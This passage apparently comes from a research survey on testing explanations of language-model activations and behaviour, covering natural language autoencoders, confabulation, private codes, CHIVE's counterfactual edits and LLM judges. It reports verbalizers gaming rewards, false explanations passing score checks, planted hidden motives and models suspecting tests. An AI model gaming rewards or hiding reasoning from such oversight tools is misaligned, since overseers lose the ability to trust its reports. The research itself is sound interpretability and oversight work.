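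Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether true claims contribute more to the reconstruction than false ones. They used a language model to split explanations into claims and check each one against the source text, and they deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

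Šekrst and Geld reply that the reconstructor may be responding to how close a claim is to the text's content rather than to whether it is true. On average, true claims are closest to the content, followed by related falsehoods and then unrelated ones, and the experiment found the same order. The experiment also tested only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was planning or believed.

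Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code hidden in word order or in the choice between synonyms, but weaker evidence against a code like the cat and dog swap, which would survive translation.

Other experiments tested explanations by their effect on the target model. The researchers took the explanation of the activation at the end of the line about the carrot and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original result from the edited one, and added the difference to the activation in Claude Opus 4.6. When the added difference was large enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common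 endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

The effect of a second edit is harder to dismiss as the result of inserting the output word directly. In the prompt, even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference in the same way. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit had not added any number. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

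Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits changed internal states that affect the model's choice. But they point out that the evidence comes from changing the model's activations and watching its behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. They also think the edits don't settle whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer. They make a similar objection to Anthropic's evidence that Claude privately suspects it is being tested. Explanations mentioned tests less often when researchers made the prompts more realistic, as expected, but a state that merely represented how artificial a prompt looked would have changed in the same way.

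NLAs have also led researchers to facts they could check elsewhere. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Russian appeared in the explanations well before the reply began, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data.

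In another test, an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive that Anthropic had trained into a model. Auditors with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the training data, and those with other tools succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. An explanation can help an auditor even if most of its details are wrong, as long as its themes are right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, because those were more often true.

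### A false start

A confabulation is a claim in an explanation that the source text contradicts or does not support. Denamganaï cites a 2026 experiment that tested whether an NLA could score well while confabulating almost all the time. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had the usual warm start. For the other, they told Claude to write statements that were related to each text but false.

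| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start nearly caught up with the NLA with the usual start in reconstruction, but 99.3 per cent of its claims about the text were false. Explanations therefore do not need to be true to score highly, at least in a model of this size. The NLA with the usual start reached an FVE of 0.70, although more than nine in ten of its claims were also false.

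One possible reason is that a few true details account for most of the score. Even when Claude tried to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA that learned to write only the final paragraph of the usual explanation, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor could learn, since they still varied with the subject of the text. The experiment does not show how much each factor contributed.

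The same researchers found that joint training does remove some kinds of bad text. They added a sentence to every warm-start example saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbalizer dropped it within the first 12 per cent of joint training. The sentence never varied, so it took up space without helping to distinguish one activation from another. A false claim that varies with the text can help distinguish them, so joint training does not push the verbalizer to drop it.

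### Changing one claim at a time

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the reconstruction score depends on each claim in an explanation, using an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 1,517 claims, a language model replaced the claim with a false alternative and left the rest of the explanation unchanged. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if this change lowers the score by more than a set amount.

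Only about 2 per cent of the claims were grounded, with a range from 1.6 per cent at the strictest threshold to 4.2 per cent at the most lenient. These are lower bounds, because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In a related check, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. The score would have been about the same if the other 98 per cent of the claims had been false, but this doesn't show that they were false.

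Dingeto then altered whole explanations to see what does affect the score. The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 0 means the reconstruction is no closer than chance and 1 means it is perfect.

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words such as "the" masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

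The small loss from paraphrasing agrees with Anthropic's result. Together with the claim-by-claim test, it suggests that the score depends on the text's general subject, which stays the same after a paraphrase or a change to one detail.

Much of the missing detail may not be in the activation. Dingeto trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information directly from activations. The probes were about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject. If an activation records that a text is about a dynasty but not which king it mentions, a verbalizer that names a king is guessing. A wrong guess barely lowers the reconstruction score, because the activation being rebuilt doesn't identify the king.

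### How much of an explanation is confabulation?

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked explanations from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each explanation into assertions and compared them with the source text. The text contradicted or did not support 92.6 per cent of the assertions for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.1 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, 76.3 per cent for Gemma-3-27B and 76.4 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. These assertions made up more than half of the words in the explanations.

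In one example, a text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. An explanation from one of the Qwen NLAs offered three other names but correctly indicated that the sentence was about someone's real name. This is what we would expect if the score depends more on getting the subject right than the details. It also explains how, in the same study, explanations full of false statements still helped a judge answer questions about the source text.

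Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 were better. The text supported 64 per cent of claims about themes, but only 28 per cent of claims that named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. The Opus NLA had an FVE of 0.61. The Qwen NLA in the false-start experiment had a higher FVE, 0.70, but its claims were true much less often. Comparing FVE across target models is therefore a poor way to tell which NLA makes more true claims.

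These percentages cover only claims that someone can check against the source text. Lek and colleagues left out predictions of later text and claims about hidden computation. Šekrst and Geld suggest assuming that the measured rate is a lower bound on how often claims about the model's reasoning are wrong, but they concede that nothing guarantees the two rates are related.

Denamganaï tested whether a language model could use the explanations to tell a true account of a conversation from false ones that changed one or two of its claims. The gain from an explanation was measured on a scale from 0 per cent, the model's result with a mismatched explanation, to 100 per cent, a perfect ranking. Explanations from the Qwen NLA gave a gain of 12 per cent and those from a Gemma NLA about 25 per cent, while the conversation itself gave 92 to 100 per cent. When the false accounts came from other conversations,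 methods based on the Qwen NLA gained 58 to 74 per cent. The explanations were much better at identifying the right conversation than at describing it, which is close to what Šekrst and Geld predicted.

The same study also looked at whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. The conversation alone was not enough to tell, so the researcher ran the model again without the hint. A probe could find this information in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. The NLAs therefore missed something that was present and relevant to oversight, and no check for false claims would have revealed the omission.

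### Private codes

The gravest failure would be a private code, in which the verbalizer and reconstructor use fluent false statements as signals.

Dingeto produced such codes in an artificial setting. Small language models learned to write template stories, each with five facts: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The NLA read an activation from a point where the model had seen the first three facts but not the last two. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation put her at a market with a mirror and added that she went on to paint, yet it scored 0.94 out of 1.

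Changing the false words "market", "mirror" and "paint" lowered the score by 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14 respectively, while changing the true word "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor was evidently using the three false words as signals. "Paint" could not have described anything in the story so far, because the activity came later. Such codes appeared in all five ordinary training runs, across two kinds of story.

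Dingeto checked whether the codes were private by scoring the same explanations with a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer. The share of coded words that affected the score fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True words that had affected the original score still affected the new one, so the drop was not simply due to a worse reconstructor.

Real NLAs may be less prone to private codes, because they start from ordinary English and are penalized for leaving it, whereas the stories had a tiny vocabulary. Denamganaï tested a reconstructor from another family of NLAs on the Qwen NLA's explanations, and it distinguished true accounts from false ones no worse than the original reconstructor. On the Gemma NLA, the original reconstructor had an advantage in some tests, which suggests a partly private convention. But both NLAs were bad at distinguishing true accounts from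 false ones, so private codes cannot be the main reason for their errors.

### Does confabulation rise with training?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during joint training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models with the same basic method and found that both this rate and the number of writing faults rose. In the false-start experiment, the NLA with the usual warm start also became less accurate, with the share of true claims falling from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent at the end.

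The studies differ in several ways that could matter.

| | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Lek and colleagues | False-start experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target models | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Author of the warm-start text | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claude |
| Maximum length of explanation | About 500 tokens | 150 tokens | 150 tokens |
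| Change in confabulation | Roughly flat | Rose | Rose |

The studies also used different judges and scored claims differently. Lek and colleagues counted any claim the text did not support as confabulated, while the judge in the false-start experiment gave partial credit for partly true claims. A more capable target model might confabulate less because its activations hold more detail or because its verbalizer is better at reading them. Short explanations might also put more pressure on the verbalizer to choose words because they help the reconstructor. None of the experiments separates these possibilities. Having one judge mark explanations from several stages of training, for both Claude and the open models, would at least show whether the disagreement comes from the NLAs or from the marking.

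Lek and colleagues found correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and an index of confabulation, but half of that index consists of writing faults, which Anthropic also found to increase. Lek and colleagues' separate measures of confabulation did rise, by up to 11 percentage points, so the two groups' findings do disagree, but by less than the correlations might suggest.

Which side is right matters less for the argument that good reconstruction indicates an accurate explanation. If true claims helped reconstruction substantially more than false ones, more training should have made confabulation rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this decline, but neither they nor anyone repeating the usual method found it.

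### Checks on a finished system

Scoring explanations with an independent reconstructor is a direct check for private codes. If an explanation scores well with the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer but badly with another, its score depends partly on a convention the other reconstructor has not learned. This check cannot find false claims written in plain English. If both reconstructors use only the general subject, an explanation that names the wrong king would score well with both.

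Changing claims one at a time shows which parts of an explanation the score supports, but the edits have to be precise. One language model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68 per cent of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text as well, and this made about seven times as many claims look grounded. Even a valid test shows only that the reconstructor uses a claim. The story about Mia shows that a reconstructor can use a false claim, so someone still has to check whether the claim is true.

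Šekrst and Geld propose adding an intervention test for claims about what a state does. An auditor would edit the claim and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction does not change, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, the auditor would use the difference to steer the target model, as Anthropic did with "rabbit" and "mouse", and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. They also want published explanations to separate claims that identify a state from claims about its role, and to label claims about its role as hypotheses until they pass such a test. This would take more work than reading a score, but much of the tooling already exists.

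Choosing among finished explanations helps little. When Dingeto had a judge pick the most truthful of five, the share of false claims fell only from 75 to 69 per cent. Truthful explanations were too rare for most sets of five to include one.

### Changing the reward

Another approach is to train the verbalizer on a better reward. To prevent gaming, Dingeto rewarded it for grounded claims. The reward went up, but the independent claim-by-claim test showed no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to game the new reward by merging and rearranging its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

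*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) reports that with a fact-checking term added to the reward, the verbalizer became more truthful without losing the information needed for reconstruction. The evidence comes from one model. The check only detects exact matches with the text, so it could discourage invented names but cannot verify claims about the model's reasoning.

Lek and colleagues change the reconstructor's task because the usual loss can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation can point right, left, up or down with equal probability. An explanation correctly says that it is horizontal, which rules out two of the four directions, but the reconstructor must still guess a single direction. If it guesses "right", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same guess would give an error of 0,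 4, 2 or 2 with equal probability, which also averages 2, so the explanation does not reduce the average loss.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and the reconstructor tries to remove the noise. Suppose the noisy copy points up and to the right. Without the explanation, the original is equally likely to have pointed up or right. If the explanation indicates that the original was horizontal, right becomes much more likely. The reward adds up how well the reconstructor removes the noise at many noise levels, so an explanation can increase the reward by narrowing the possibilities even when it doesn't change the best single guess.

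The table gives the percentage of assertions that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Retrained with the usual loss | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | None | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA's explanations also had fewer writing faults and were on average about as useful for answering questions. Confabulation stayed near or below its level after the warm start instead of rising. This is a clear improvement over the usual loss, but most assertions were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward, like the old one, favours text that helps predict the activation and can reward unsupported wording. Flow-NLA also differs from the retrained NLAs in how its reconstructor is initialised and updated, so the new loss may not account for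 the whole difference.

### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's own remedy, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), changes the target model instead of the NLA. Engineers first choose the content that they want to remain readable, such as whether certain words have appeared recently. While the target model trains, small linear predictors try to read that content from its activations, and their errors count towards the loss:

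total loss = language-modelling loss + w × predictors' loss

The weight w sets how much training rewards readability relative to predicting text, so the model learns to store the chosen content in a form that a simple probe can find.

With the template stories, new NLAs trained on RECAP models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no private codes appeared. RECAP increased prediction loss by 0.001 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 0.1 per cent less probability on average. The improvement was partial on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. About 44 per cent of the words the verbalizer reported had appeared, compared with 6 per cent for a Pythia model without RECAP.

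The probe was more trustworthy than the verbalizer. Given one true and one false claim about the chosen words, it rated the true one higher 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without RECAP. This is a reason to check the explanation against the probe rather than accept it because of its score.

Dingeto also simulated someone who edits explanations to hide a lie from the reconstruction score. The editor replaced a true word with whichever false word hurt the score least. This removed about 87 per cent of the penalty that a random false word would have received, which left the score nearly useless for catching the lie. Editing an explanation does not change the activation that the probe reads, and the probe on the RECAP model still rated true words above these false ones 95 per cent of the time. The probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

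RECAP gave the probe no advantage on words that engineers had not chosen in advance, so it cannot help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. NLAs are most attractive in that situation, as when nobody had thought to ask whether Claude took a user for a Russian speaker. RECAP also has to remain part of the target model's training. When Dingeto continued training Pythia without the predictors, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps, although applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

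A correct reading of an activation shows what it stores, but not whether the model uses it. When Dingeto altered activations in a RECAP model, the model's behaviour barely changed, so it may have kept the chosen content readable without using it. An explanation that mentioned this content would be accurate but might not be faithful.

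## Scoring explanations by predicting behaviour

Researchers can test an explanation of a model's behaviour by measuring how much it helps a scorer, usually another language model, predict what the original model will do on changed inputs. This property is called counterfactual simulatability.

### The gain from an explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this test to free-form explanations. Suppose a model says eagles can fly because "all birds can fly". A reader would then expect it to say penguins can fly, and if it doesn't, the explanation has misled the reader. In a similar case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but then said pork belly would not be hard to find there.

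People who read explanations from GPT-4 and an older model correctly predicted the models' answers to yes-or-no questions about 80 per cent of the time. How plausible they found an explanation had almost no correlation (0.01) with how accurately they predicted the model's answers from it. The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because, as *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) points out, a reader may predict an answer from general knowledge and ignore the explanation.

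Mayne and colleagues therefore have the scorer predict each answer twice, once with the explanation and once without it:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

normalized gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose a scorer predicts a model's diagnoses for 100 changed patient cases and gets 70 right without the explanations and 79 right with them. The gain in accuracy is 0.09. The scorer made 30 errors without the explanations and makes nine fewer with them, so the normalized gain is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30.

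Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from real data on health, business and ethics. Most pairs differed in no more than two features. The models' explanations of their own answers improved predictions by an average of 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11 to 37 per cent when normalized. But in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five scorers to the wrong prediction.

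### Leakage

In many earlier tests, the scorer had to predict the model's answer to the same question that the explanation was about. An explanation such as "the answer is B" makes this easy without giving any reason for the answer, a problem called leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that even explanations written by people leak the answer about 85 per cent of the time for one set of commonsense questions, and 97 per cent for questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A good explanation may well mention the answer, but a scorer that only needs to find the answer will also do well with a bad explanation.

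Hase and colleagues corrected for leakage by having the scorer predict the answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. They then calculated the leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS:

LAS = ½ (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for other explanations)

Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations leak, and they raise the scorer's accuracy from 70 to 100 per cent. The other 20 lower its accuracy from 60 to 50 per cent. The ordinary gain is 22 points, mostly because so many of the explanations leak. LAS gives the two groups equal weight, so it is ½(30 − 10), or 10 points.

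The correction can reverse a comparison. On the commonsense questions, the scorer predicted 92 per cent of answers with one system's explanations and 90 per cent with human explanations. But LAS was −1 point for the system's explanations and 15 points for the human ones.

LAS only partly removes the effect of leakage. In the example, the whole 30-point gain for leaking explanations could come from the answers they state, and LAS only limits that group's weight to half of the score. Testing on changed inputs is a better remedy, because the answer to the new question may differ from the answer to the original.

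### What the input text already gives away

Descriptions of activations have a related problem. An activation comes from a text, and a capable model can answer many questions from the text alone. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They asked whether published tests of activation-reading systems require any privileged information.

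In one such test, the target model processes a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and a second model uses the target's activations to name the country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, the second model answered 64 per cent of questions correctly using a method called LIT and 38 per cent using another, Patchscopes. It also got 64 per cent when it received only the text. Ministral 8B got 68 per cent from the text alone, compared with 61 using LIT and 27 using Patchscopes. A system could therefore pass this test without learning anything from the activations that was not in the text.

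A system that uses the activations may only be recovering the input text from them. The researchers trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then had an ordinary language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. On most kinds of question, this method did about as well as LIT.

A fairer test needs facts that the target model has learned and the reading model has not. The researchers trained target models on the home countries, favourite foods and other details of invented people. When both the names and the details were made up, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on every kind of question, although the target had learned the facts. In another version, the names were realistic but the details were shuffled, so that a name no longer predicted a country. The reading model's answers then matched the usual associations better than they matched what the target had learned,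 so they apparently came from its own assumptions. The experiments used small models and did not include NLAs, which might do better.

### CHIVE

In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?*, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced a harder test. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds odd things that a model does in ordinary use and runs experiments to find out why. It works in four steps:

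1. Sampling. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Screening. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 per cent of the time. It then writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. Investigation. An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and has another model apply the fixed question to every answer.
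4. Verification. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard weakly supported investigations.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a code function, randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. randomNum(10, 2) therefore gives values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. With "upper" and "lower", it still appeared 57 per cent of the time. Gemma's answers were evidently based on the names rather than the arithmetic.

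Karvonen and colleagues take the correct answers only from measured results, not from the agent's written explanations, although these are often convincing. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the researchers left out anything in between. The false claims are plausible, since the agent selected each of those edits as worth trying. Filters also removed vague causes, results that could not be reproduced and edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

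A predictor model reads the transcript (the prompt and Gemma's answer) and estimates the probability that each claim is true. Some predictors can also use one of three tools up to five times: an NLA, a sparse autoencoder with descriptions of its features, or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). The table gives the AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
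|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also did not help with a second target model, or when the researchers allowed more queries and had an AI agent spend a night improving the prompts.

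### Why the tools did not help

The tools did affect the predictions. With the NLA, Claude predicted more often that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that mattered and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on those that did not, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main reason is that the tools seldom connect cause and effect. The tools' output usually mentions both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor already has both in the transcript. Of 479 true claims, only three came with an NLA description that explicitly linked the two as cause and effect. Weaker hints of a link were more common but added almost nothing to what the transcript showed.

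Some hints were misleading. When a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not stop the behaviour.

The same kinds of tools had helped auditors find secrets and motives that researchers had trained into a model. A planted secret tends to show up in the activations as a topic that isn't in the prompt, so it stands out. But the cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt.

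Defenders of these tools also argue that they suggest ideas nobody would otherwise have had. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which an NLA had pointed Anthropic's researchers to a cause, including the model that answered English prompts in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the NLA's suggestion was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. However, it is easier to pick out an explanation once you know which one to look for, and the tools may still help find odd behaviour in the first place.

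### What CHIVE does not cover

Anyone who can run the target model can answer CHIVE's questions by running the edit, without a tool. Researchers most need the tools when no clean experiment exists, for example to find out whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also note in their summary that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple mistakes or odd choices. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly in the activations.

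Anthropic's safety reports also tend to use the tools for claims about what a model believed, such as that it thought a way around its permissions was legitimate. CHIVE does not test such claims directly. But the claim in that example is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it thought the method illegitimate, which is a prediction about its behaviour in changed circumstances.

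The test also excludes tools that alter activations, since altering them would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some results may be unpredictable without making the edit. Even so, the tools failed on questions with simple, checkable causes, which gives little reason to trust them on harder ones. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and reporting what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

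### Rewarding explanations for prediction

A developer can also train an explainer to write explanations that improve prediction. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. When they planted cues in the questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, training made a monitor 35 points more accurate at detecting whether the cue had changed the answer. With more varied changes to the questions, prediction improved by only 2 points. A large gain on planted cues may therefore be weak evidence that other explanations have improved.

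A model rewarded for agreement between its explanations and its behaviour can earn the reward by changing either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Self-CTRL*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for rules about how it handles certain kinds of request, and separately recorded its responses to such requests. In one example, Llama said it would refuse to produce discriminatory content but then agreed to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. A jury of language models rewarded Llama when a response complied with the stated rule.

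Explanation training changed only the rules. The normalized gain in predicting refusals rose from −0.09 to 0.81. In a second test, on new requests that the model should refuse according to the rules, it refused 36 per cent before training and 92 per cent afterwards. The explanations now matched the behaviour more closely, so an explanation that previously predicted a refusal might now correctly predict that the model would comply.

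Behaviour training changed the responses to fit the rules. The success rate of attacks from a standard set of harmful requests fell from 15 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but the model also refused more harmless requests (10 per cent, up from 1). The jury's scores rose, but the normalized gain fell to −0.29, so the rules misled an outside predictor more than before. Pres and colleagues suggest that the rules were still vague, and that the Llama jury and the outside predictor, Gemini, may have interpreted them differently. Training both sides at once gave a gain of 0.66 and an attack success rate of 3.5 per cent.

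Agreement is also easy to achieve with a vague rule. The models often settled on "be safe", which fits almost any response if the model decides what counts as safe. The researchers discouraged this by asking for specific conditions and choosing jurors with different ethical outlooks, who would probably disagree about a vague rule. These measures do not help if the test requests are too easy. If a model complies with every request in the training data, a vague rule can score as well as a precise one, because nothing tests when the model would refuse.

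*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by keeping the target model fixed and changing only the explanations. Its targets are reward models, which score chatbot answers. The explainer reads two answers and proposes what quality might explain the higher score. Another model then adds that quality to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher score falls, the proposal passes, and the explainer learns to prefer proposals like it.

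Across three reward models and three explainers, the share of proposed causes that passed both edits rose from 25–40 per cent to 38–48 per cent. Accuracy in predicting which answer the reward model preferred reached 82 to 92 per cent, even though more than half of the proposed causes failed at least one edit. Separately, He, Wu and colleagues used the explanations to find biases in a reward model and retrained it to remove them. Such retraining may make a previously accurate explanation false.

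Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on CHIVE's results. The models became about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 at predicting the effects of edits on their own behaviour. But when the models learned to write full explanations, the explanations helped weak scorers and misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. The same explanation can thus have a positive gain with one scorer and a negative gain with another, so a gain means little unless the researcher names the scorer.

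It is unclear whether models have special insight into their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers improved predictions of their behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers, even when those other models were stronger. But in CHIVE's training experiments, a model trained on its own record predicted its behaviour no better than a different model trained on the same record. The results may differ because Mayne and colleagues used short descriptions of patients, employees and the like, while CHIVE used messy conversations.

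### When the wrong cause predicts correctly

CHIVE also found a case in which a model's stated reason would pass many prediction tests despite being wrong. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 attempts, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. But the choice depended far more on the show's position at the top of the list than on its fame. When the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it only four times in 30, about as often as if it had picked two shows at random.

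Suppose a researcher tests the two explanations on 20 changed prompts. Eighteen change the requested length or style of the story but leave the show at the top, and the other two move the show to the end. For simplicity, suppose the model always picks the show when it comes first and never when it comes last.

| Explanation given to the scorer | Correct when first (of 18) | Correct when last (of 2) | Accuracy |
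|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 | 0.60 |
| "It picks the show because it is famous" | 18 | 0 | 0.90 |
| "It picks the show because it is first" | 18 | 2 | 1.00 |

The false explanation has a gain of 0.30 and a normalized gain of 0.75, which would be an excellent result in any of these studies. If the researcher had left out the last two prompts, the false explanation would have scored as well as the true one. Adding more prompts of the first kind would not help tell the two explanations apart, because fame and position always occur together in those prompts.

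A moral dilemma from Mayne and colleagues' study shows the same problem. GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, saying it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Staying on course had spared the women in the first version, so the stated principle and a preference for saving women predicted the same choice until the swap.

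The choice of changed inputs decides which false causes a test can detect. Mayne and colleagues prefer real cases because artificial edits can produce nonsense, such as a patient with medically inconsistent symptoms. But in real cases, a false cause may still occur alongside the true one, which makes the two hard to tell apart. CHIVE's edits can separate them if the agent thinks of the right edit and changes nothing else. The rewrites in *RewardExplainer* may not always separate them. If a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, adding a worked example will raise an answer's score and removing one will lower it, because both edits also change the length. The false explanation that the model rewards worked examples would therefore pass both tests.

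A failed prediction does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. Chen and colleagues imagine a model whose explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, but which answers "no" when asked whether pigs can. The model may be applying its stated rule consistently but misclassifying pigs as non-omnivores.

Even an explanation that predicts the effect of every edit describes only how the model's output depends on its input. Two models could both pick the first show on any list, one because it gives more weight to early items and the other because it stops at the first suitable one. The explanation "It picks the show because it is first" would be equally true of both and earn the same score.

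## Language models as graders of explanations

Scores based on prediction or reconstruction check what follows from an explanation against a record of what the target model did. A language model judge grades an explanation by reading it, and may not have such a record. Researchers use judges because they can grade explanations of any form, including those that make no simple prediction. The validity of the grades depends on what the researchers show the judge.

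### What a judge can check

Language models grade explanations in two main ways. One is to score the explanation against a rubric, with criteria such as "names a specific trigger" or "does not contradict itself". The other is to compare the explanation with a reference, usually a human expert's description, and check whether the two agree.

Suppose an explainer describes the "stop" feature as "the word 'start' after a negative contraction". A judge with only a rubric could give this full marks because it is clear, specific and consistent, while a judge with the correct reference would reject it. But if the expert's reference were only "the word 'stop'", a judge that followed it strictly would mark down an explainer that correctly added "after a negative contraction".

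| What the judge receives | What it can check | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and rubric | Clarity, detail, consistency | Every claim about the target model |
| Explanation and expert's reference | Whether the two agree | The expert was right and left nothing out |
| Explanation and recorded evidence | Whether the claims fit the evidence | The evidence is representative |

The last row includes the judges that compared claims from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) with the source text. These judges could check only claims about that text.

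Language model judges, like essay scorers, may not measure qualities separately even when the rubric lists them separately. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that judges often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and that they confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance.

### Six published circuits

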